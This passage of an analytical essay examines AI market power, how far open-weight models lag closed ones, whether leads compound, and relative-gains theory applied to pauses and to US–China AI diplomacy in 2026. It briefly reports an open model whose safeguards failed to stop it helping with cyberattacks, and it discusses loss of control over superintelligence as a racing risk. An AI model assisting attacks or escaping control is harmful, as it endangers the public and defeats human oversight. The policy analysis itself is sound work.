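Fixed attention can't explain why commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, because customers don't see an app until it is released. Human review explains that gap better. For the apps that were released, Demirer and colleagues suggest that either quality was low or customers need time to find and adopt them, but their data can't separate the two explanations. A store could test this by promoting a random selection of new apps. If the promoted apps gained users and total use rose, difficulty finding the apps had been limiting use. If they only took users from other apps, attention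 was probably fixed, and if they gained hardly any users, the apps probably weren't good enough.

Other markets show both effects. The number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. On one stock-image marketplace, an influx of AI images pushed out some established sellers. That market looks much more like a contest for a limited number of buyers.

### Whether adoption concentrates industries

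If rivals all adopt the same model, none of them gains an edge from access to it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in a year. So did more than 30 per cent of the Global 2000, a list of large companies worldwide. Anthropic had over 11,900 customers spending that much in September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier.

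Spending on AI is less evenly spread than access to it. About 250 customers spent at least $10 million each, and Freedom Bunker claims that 1 per cent of companies account for 80 per cent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Heavy users may be pulling ahead of their competitors, but some probably buy AI to resell in their own products. These figures don't show whether AI is making industries more concentrated. That would require comparing the market shares of early and late adopters over several years.

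The supply of AI is already concentrated. The two leading developers had a combined run rate of $105 billion in August 2026, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion, according to You and Bye. But customers still have choices. On 30 November, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year (EconoTimes, *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter*, 2026).

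### When market share becomes power

A seller has power over customers when it can impose worse terms without losing their business. The firm with costs of 9.90 has the whole market but almost no such power, because it loses every sale if it charges more than 10.

Anthropic ran into this limit when it announced that it would keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days. Retool, a software company, had promised its customers that their data would be deleted, so it never used the model. It uses OpenAI's models instead, and its chief executive, David Hsu, estimates that it spends about 20 per cent less on them than it would on Anthropic's. Anthropic has since given some customers control over the stored data. AI developers can also depend on their customers. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one of them could hurt it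 badly.

Customers may find it harder to leave as they build more of their work around one supplier. In the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025. Replacing two products is usually harder than replacing one, though these customers may simply like both.

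A market leader can also use its success to gain power elsewhere. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public, while OpenAI had to reduce the size of its latest funding round. Money can buy chips, smaller companies and political influence, even over people who have never been customers. Spending commitments can also limit a company's choices, and Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

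The danger to customers would grow if a major rival went out of business. OpenAI reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to cover operating losses at the third-quarter rate for about three years. But it has around $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade. If OpenAI failed, Anthropic could raise its prices only so far before customers moved to Google or to open-weight models. A company that needed a capability neither offered would have to pay Anthropic's price or do without.

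## How long an AI lead lasts and whether it grows

A customer with no alternative to Anthropic has to pay its price only until another developer catches up. How long a lead lasts also limits the leader's advantage in other contests. Most published measurements of lead time compare closed models, which developers run on their own computers, with open-weight models, because once an open-weight model has a capability, anyone can download that model.

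### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

The estimated lag depends on what "significantly better" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. Their margins of error overlap so much that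 Kimi might be the better model. The average lag is four months under this test, and six if the open model must have the higher score.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

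That range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated attack than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. AISI also warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in April. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American test that July, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, while leading American models reached 28.5. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

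*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figure for the lag. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring only on release day therefore understates the lag, which keeps growing until a better open model appears.

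| Source | What it measured | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | July | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | July | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December | 3 months |

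### What public comparisons miss

These figures show when the public gets a capability, which may be long after its developer had it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a new method for solving some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. Anthropic said the method could not become a practical attack on widely used systems. It had found the method with unreleased Claude models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*, so a comparison of public models could not have included them. If a developer uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a public lag of four months means a real lead of seven months.

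Other models are only partly public. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber functions. Those testers may be far ahead of anyone with an open model. A criminal who has only the public version may get more help from a weaker open model that does not refuse. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks in the July test.

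Epoch AI gives another reason to think the true gap is larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. However, AISI did not tune its set-up for open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, in which the recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. A government can afford that many chips, but a local campaign would have to pay a hosting company to run the model.

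The open-weight lag measures how far the public is behind the frontier. The gap between two governments or companies that each train secret models may be much smaller or much larger.

### From months to an edge

To compare leads, it helps to turn months into a ratio. If capability doubles every D months, a leader that is L months ahead has an edge of

edge = 2^(L/D)

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
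|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Capability here usually means the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to such data from METR, a research non-profit. Tom's Hardware reports that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that task length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

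The measured lag of 4.4 months is how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now, so the edge should be calculated with the closed models' doubling time of 5.5 months. This gives closed models an edge of 2^(4.4/5.5), or a factor of about 1.7. Open models double faster, so they would need only about three months to reach the level closed models have today, and they would take the lead in about 11 months if both trends continued. This forecast is uncertain because it extends curves fitted to past releases, and Mozilla has an interest in the result because it campaigns for open models.

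A shorter lag does not always mean a smaller edge. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed in July 2026 that the model was about six months behind, fewer than before, "but the months are denser now". AISI's cyber figures illustrate this. Its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that pace, open models' 2025 lag of six to ten months meant that the leading models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. If the doubling time had fallen to 5.5 months by 2026, as in Mozilla's more general data, a lag of four to seven months would give the same ratio.

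A ratio of task lengths is not a ratio of fighting or campaigning strength, however. Suppose a model that completes tasks of h hours half the time completes a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t). A leader with h = 8 then compares with a rival with h = 4 as follows:

| Length of task | Rival succeeds | Leader succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 99% |
| 6 hours | 40% | 57% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 17% |

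If drafting a reply to a voter is a five-minute task, the better model makes a campaign only about 1 per cent stronger. In a contest with a decisiveness of r = 10, the campaign then has a 53 per cent chance of winning. Putting the task-length ratio of 2 directly into Tullock's formula would give 99.9 per cent. The advantage is larger on long tasks, such as planning a complicated cyberattack, but even there the better model does not quite double the success rate.

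### Lead times and the length of a contest

A four-month lead is very long for a hacker and very short for an army in a long war:

| Contest | Typical length | What fits into a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy network | 15 hours | About 190 attacks in a row |
| Ardennes campaign, 1944–45 | About six weeks | The whole campaign |
| Software sold on one-year contracts | One year | Renewals by a third of customers |
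| American presidential term | Four years | A twelfth of the term |
| War in Ukraine, up to December 2026 | Almost five years | About 7 per cent of the war |

When a lead comes matters as much as how long it lasts. If a campaign gains a four-month lead at a random point in a four-year term, the lead has a 1 in 12 chance of covering polling day. If the campaign also needs two months to use its advantage, the chance falls to 1 in 24. A candidate cannot move the election, but hackers and generals can often choose when to attack, so they can wait until they have a lead.

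Both sides also need time to put a model to use. If the leader needs a months to adopt it and the rival needs b months once it has caught up, the leader's advantage in the field lasts

L + b − a months

If both need the same time, the result is L. A negative result means the rival puts the capability into service first, as in the earlier examples of armies that adopt AI slowly.

In cyber conflict, attackers often have the advantage because they can adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot update its defences that quickly. If the hospital needs a year, the gang has nearly a year's advantage even if both get the same model on the same day.

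An attacker can succeed without the most advanced AI. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. An attacker only had to finish before the update reached users, so it made no difference that closed models were six or seven months ahead.

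Defenders can still use the months before a dangerous capability reaches open models. On 2 December 2026, three American agencies called for faster upgrades to the country's digital infrastructure because they expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get AI that can find weaknesses in encryption. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies gave no timetable.

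### Whether leads compound

A temporary lead is more worrying if it helps the leader win the next one. In *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996), the political scientist John Matthews argued that states have most reason to worry about relative gains when those gains are cumulative, meaning that an advantage today makes it easier to gain another tomorrow. In Grieco's formula, a state that expects gains to accumulate should have a higher k.

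Whether competition over AI has an end point also depends on how long a lead lasts and whether it grows. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no "GDP race", because no level of GDP ends the competition. If AI never gives anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a country that falls behind may eventually catch up. People who expect a decisive lead often argue that AI will speed up AI research.

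Faster research affects the edge and the lead time differently. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one always four months behind. At today's pace, capability doubles every four months. When AI speeds up research by a factor of s, the edge becomes

edge = 2^(sL/D)

| Pace of research, compared with today | Lead time | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 4 months | 2 |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 4 |
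| Five times as fast | 4 months | 32 |
| Ten times as fast | 4 months | 1,024 |

The leader's advantage becomes enormous even though the follower is never more than four months behind. This advantage is still a ratio of task lengths, with the limits described above. A steady lag between open and closed models is therefore weak evidence against compounding, and the pace of progress at the frontier is more informative.

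The lead time grows only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. That could happen if the leader uses its revenue to buy chips the follower can't afford, or keeps its best research model private. The lead time can also shrink, because followers learn from leaders. thezvi thinks that distillation (training one model on another's output) explains part of Kimi K3's success, and that Moonshot probably used Claude's output.

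The measured lags show no clear trend. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, while AISI found a shrinking gap in cyber. Raschka found that several leading open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release. If the largest developers' advantages in money and chips were making it steadily harder to catch up, these lags should have grown more.

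The best evidence on the pace of research comes from inside the laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so these figures may be too high. Even so, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

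The two results are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace, and 90 per cent to produce the tenfold acceleration in Chan and colleagues' scenario. But the share that Claude leads has been rising quickly, so a calculation based on August's figure could soon be out of date.

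Cunningham and colleagues judged in 2026 that the feedback loops between AI and AI research were "not currently strong enough" for runaway progress. Some laboratory leaders make much stronger claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His co-founder Jack Clark forecast a 60 per cent chance of self-improvement by 2028, which also implies that the loop could become much stronger soon.

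A loop can exist without running away. Suppose a better model speeds up research by 10 per cent, and the extra progress leads to a further speed-up f times as large, then another f times as large as that, and so on. If f is less than 1, the total is

10 + 10f + 10f² + … = 10/(1 − f) per cent

At f = 0.5 the effect stops growing once it totals 20 per cent, but at f = 1 or above it never stops growing. Amodei could be right that the loop has started even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that f is still below 1. Laboratory leaders see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders don't, but they also benefit when investors believe a small lead will grow.

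A leader can also give up part of its lead deliberately. The Straits Times reports that Amodei said in early December 2026 that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. If a developer with a four-month lead lost six weeks of progress this way while its rivals carried on, its lead would shrink to about two and a half months. The lead would stay at four months if the rivals paused for the same six weeks.

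## Whether rivals who fear each other's gains can cooperate on AI

A developer may want a pause and still wait for its rivals to stop first, because it would lose part of its lead by pausing alone. Governments face the same difficulty over agreements on AI. In the early 1990s, political scientists worked out when this difficulty should prevent cooperation.

### When a rival's gain is dangerous

Powell (1991) argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that a state's concern for relative gains depends on its circumstances. The states in his model want only to do well for themselves, but they still worry about a partner's larger gain if the partner could turn it into military force with acceptable losses. If the losses from fighting would be too great, the same states can accept unequal bargains.

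The following illustration is much simpler than Powell's model. Two equally strong states, A and B, each hold half of a region worth 100 units, and a war would give the winner all of it. An agreement would bring A 10 units and B 14. Let g be the gap between their gains, s the amount that each unit of the gap adds to B's chance of victory, and c the cost of fighting as a share of the region's value. If B attacks, it can expect a share of 0.5 + sg − c, compared with the 0.5 it already has. Attacking therefore pays only if

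s × g > c

| | Advantage hard to use | Advantage easy to use |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of victory per unit (s) | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| B's chance of victory | 54% | 70% |
| Cost of fighting, for each side | 10 units | 10 units |
| B's expected result from attacking | Loses 6 units | Gains 10 units |
| A's decision | Accepts the agreement | Refuses it |

In the second case, A would gain 10 units from the agreement and then expect to lose 30 in the war (20 from its worse odds and 10 from the fighting). A's preferences are the same in both columns. An observer who used Grieco's formula would conclude that A was much more sensitive to relative gains in the second case, even though only the usefulness of B's advantage had changed.

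The parties can still save the agreement. At 5 points per unit, an attack is worthwhile only if the gap is more than 2 units, so B could hand over 1.1 units and reduce the gap to 1.8. They could also increase the losses from war.

Miller warns in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that the threat of retaliation supports cooperation only if the victim survives to retaliate. If one side can eliminate the other, there is no next round, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma no longer describes their situation.

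War between nuclear powers would normally do enormous damage to both sides, so they should be able to tolerate large gaps in what they gain from AI. AI that could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces would be an exception, because it would make victory more likely and reduce the damage the attacker suffers. Cyberattacks are another difficult case. The attacker gains much less than it would from a war but also loses much less, so even a modest advantage may be worth using.

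### How the number of rivals matters

Snidal found that relative gains obstruct cooperation mainly when there are only two parties. Suppose every state starts with 100 units of power, and an agreement between A and B brings A 10 units and B 12. If they are the only two states, A's share of all power falls from 50 to 49.5 per cent. If there are eight other states, A's share rises from 10 to 10.8 per cent, because A has gained on all eight.

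| Number of states | A's share at the start | If A signs with B | If A refuses and C takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 49.5% | There is no C |
| 3 | 33.3% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

Adding a single state reverses the result in this example. It also makes refusal risky for A, because B can sign with another state and leave A behind both of them.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated both models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realists' argument. Such assumptions can matter a lot. The table counts shares of all power, which treats every state as an equal threat. If A fears only B, the other eight states are irrelevant, and A has gone from equality to 110 units against B's 112. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend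 on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. One reason could be dependence on a partner, which worries realists even where war is unlikely. In reply, Powell defended using different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints.

Grieco's objection to Snidal is strongest for competition between the United States and China, because each sees the other as its main rival in frontier AI. Snidal's argument should apply better to companies. Several American developers are within months of one another, so one that refuses to cooperate with a competitor may fall behind the others.

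### Sabotage or a verified agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the same premise as Waltz and conclude that states "seek to preserve their relative power" for security. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give one state either of two military advantages. One is "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. The other is a "strategic monopoly", which would let the state overcome nuclear deterrence.

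A rival that sees such an advantage coming has reason to act before it arrives. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to threaten sabotage, from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

The threat of sabotage deters a bid for dominance only if the sabotage is likely enough to work. Suppose a bid requires spending 30 units and returns 100 if it succeeds. It loses 10 units on average if rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, but gains 10 if their chance is 60 per cent. Rivals must also be able to see the project, which helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency about data centres. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they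 would escalate.

They reject a voluntary halt to AI development once it produces dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, because armies want those capabilities. Without verification, each side would also suspect the other of continuing in secret. They do expect rivals to cooperate in keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. This fits Powell's argument, since such cooperation makes both governments safer without giving either much to use against the other.

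Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept, for the sake of argument, two premises of those who want the United States to race. The first developer of superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and put their survival first. They argue that if both premises are true, a racing state has to get past three dangers:

1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack first. If its spies can steal the model, the leader loses its advantage, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.
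2. **Loss of control.** Slow progress would let rivals keep up, so only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage. Rapid progress also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system.
3. **Concentration of power.** The few people who controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions as well as foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even then. They give these example payoffs:

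| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, their own table swaps the 0 and the 2, but their text supports this version.)

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above one ninth, or 11 per cent, so the state needs very little trust. A concern for relative gains raises that figure. With Grieco's coefficient k, racing alone is worth 2 + 2k and holding back alone is worth −2k, so the state holds back only if

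p > (1 + 2k)/9

| Sensitivity to relative gains (k) | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 4 or more | No amount is enough |

Snidal had also concluded that relative gains matter much less when the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and these figures are consistent with that. A state can care a good deal about its relative position and still cooperate, but it will want better evidence that its rival is cooperating too.

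The weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Suppose that winning the race is worth 20, failing is worth nothing and mutual restraint is worth 10. A state with a 70 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three dangers has a 34 per cent chance of avoiding them all, so racing is worth about 7. If the chance of avoiding each danger is 80 per cent, racing is worth slightly more than 10, and the state will race even against a rival it trusts completely. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their conclusion holds only if governments think the combined danger is large enough.

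Even a government that recognises the danger of losing control of superintelligence may race to build it. In one example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision.

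Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That seems less likely after 2026, when companies were speeding up AI research with models they also sold to ordinary programmers. Inspectors would need to know what the models in a data centre were working on, as well as how many chips it had. A government choosing a target for sabotage would need the same information.

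### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety conditions for developing more powerful models, once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, even if its competitors did not pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a revision in February removed this commitment when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

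The revised rule makes sense for a single company, since a pause shorter than its lead leaves it in front. It works badly if every company adopts it, because only one can be the leader, and if the top companies are close together, none of them has to pause. They are probably most tempted to neglect safety when they are that close.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

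Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps that September. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, developers in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek coordination with China. He argued that coordination would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He was offering the companies an absolute gain in safety without a change in their relative positions.

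The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The endorsement required little of them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google later released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

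On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation and confirmed that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model. Anthropic accepted the delay of at least six weeks without any promise that its rivals would do the same. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence against the view that rivals never voluntarily let competitors gain on them.

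There are reasons not to make too much of it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and had just gone public, so it could withstand a delay better than most. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would make about 1.8 times the previous year's progress even if it stopped completely for six weeks.

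If Katzke and Futerman are right about the game, a visible pause should encourage others to pause. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes the other companies' statements at the time of Amodei's essay. OpenAI's leaders wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Microsoft's AI chief said regulation was essential. None of these statements included a matching delay. But a few days is too short to judge the response, and a competitor might reasonably want proof that Anthropic had stopped.

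Amodei and OpenAI propose rules that would affect AI companies' relative positions differently. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If every company waits equally long, the leader keeps its lead time. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. While the leader was held at a threshold, followers could catch up. A leader that cares about relative gains should therefore prefer the waiting period, while a follower with the same concern should prefer the thresholds.

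Smaller companies may dislike both. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. A rule that cost every developer $20 million a year would take half the revenue of a company earning $40 million and almost none of the revenue of one earning $80 billion. Both would have less money, but the larger company would gain on the smaller. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to cover only frontier companies, which answers much of this objection. That limit would not stop the leading companies from influencing rules that later entrants will have to follow.

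A law that bound only American companies would also affect the country's lead over China. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If American companies trained two generations of models a year and waited 90 days after each, the waits would total about six months a year. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the waits. Still, the calculation helps explain why Amodei wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China while calling for a slowdown at home.

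He hopes Anthropic's example will pull competitors into a "race to the top" on safety, and thinks this works best when Anthropic leads, but he acknowledges that staying ahead also makes the whole field move faster. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

### What the United States and China agreed to

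The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI safety. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. So even a government that cares only about its relative position can have a reason to negotiate, although its rival may be using the talks for the same purpose.

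In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. A warning that an AI system has escaped its developers' control could help both countries a great deal, and neither could easily use it to win a war.

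Chips are much easier to turn into power, and the two governments have not cooperated on them. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the American government tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exports of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require licences, except for companies headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. As the rule shows, a state that is refused a technology by its rival can look for it in third countries, so the rival has to control what those countries receive.

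After the Shenzhen meeting, American treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also says that American laboratories must keep their lead and that the agreement has "nothing to do with competition". His claim about competition is plausible as long as both armies keep the promise, since both face the same restriction. But an army that secretly let AI launch attacks could react faster than one that waited for a person, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

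The commitment may also be looser than Bessent made it sound. Xi's words in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, are about guarding against AI's risks and keeping it under human control, and don't mention military operations. Trump opposed global AI rules on the same visit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

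So far the governments' conduct fits Powell's argument fairly well, since they have agreed on warnings and human control while restricting what a rival could use to become stronger. Their conduct gives less support to the claim that MAIM already governs their relations, because they have openly relied on export controls and negotiations, although successful sabotage might never become public.

According to HeadTopics, Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them. China would gain computing power and Nvidia would gain sales, but the United States would already have better chips. China may not accept such terms. Bessent said it had ordered few of the H200 chips it can already buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. If so, China is giving up an immediate absolute gain to become less dependent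 on its rival, even though Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind.
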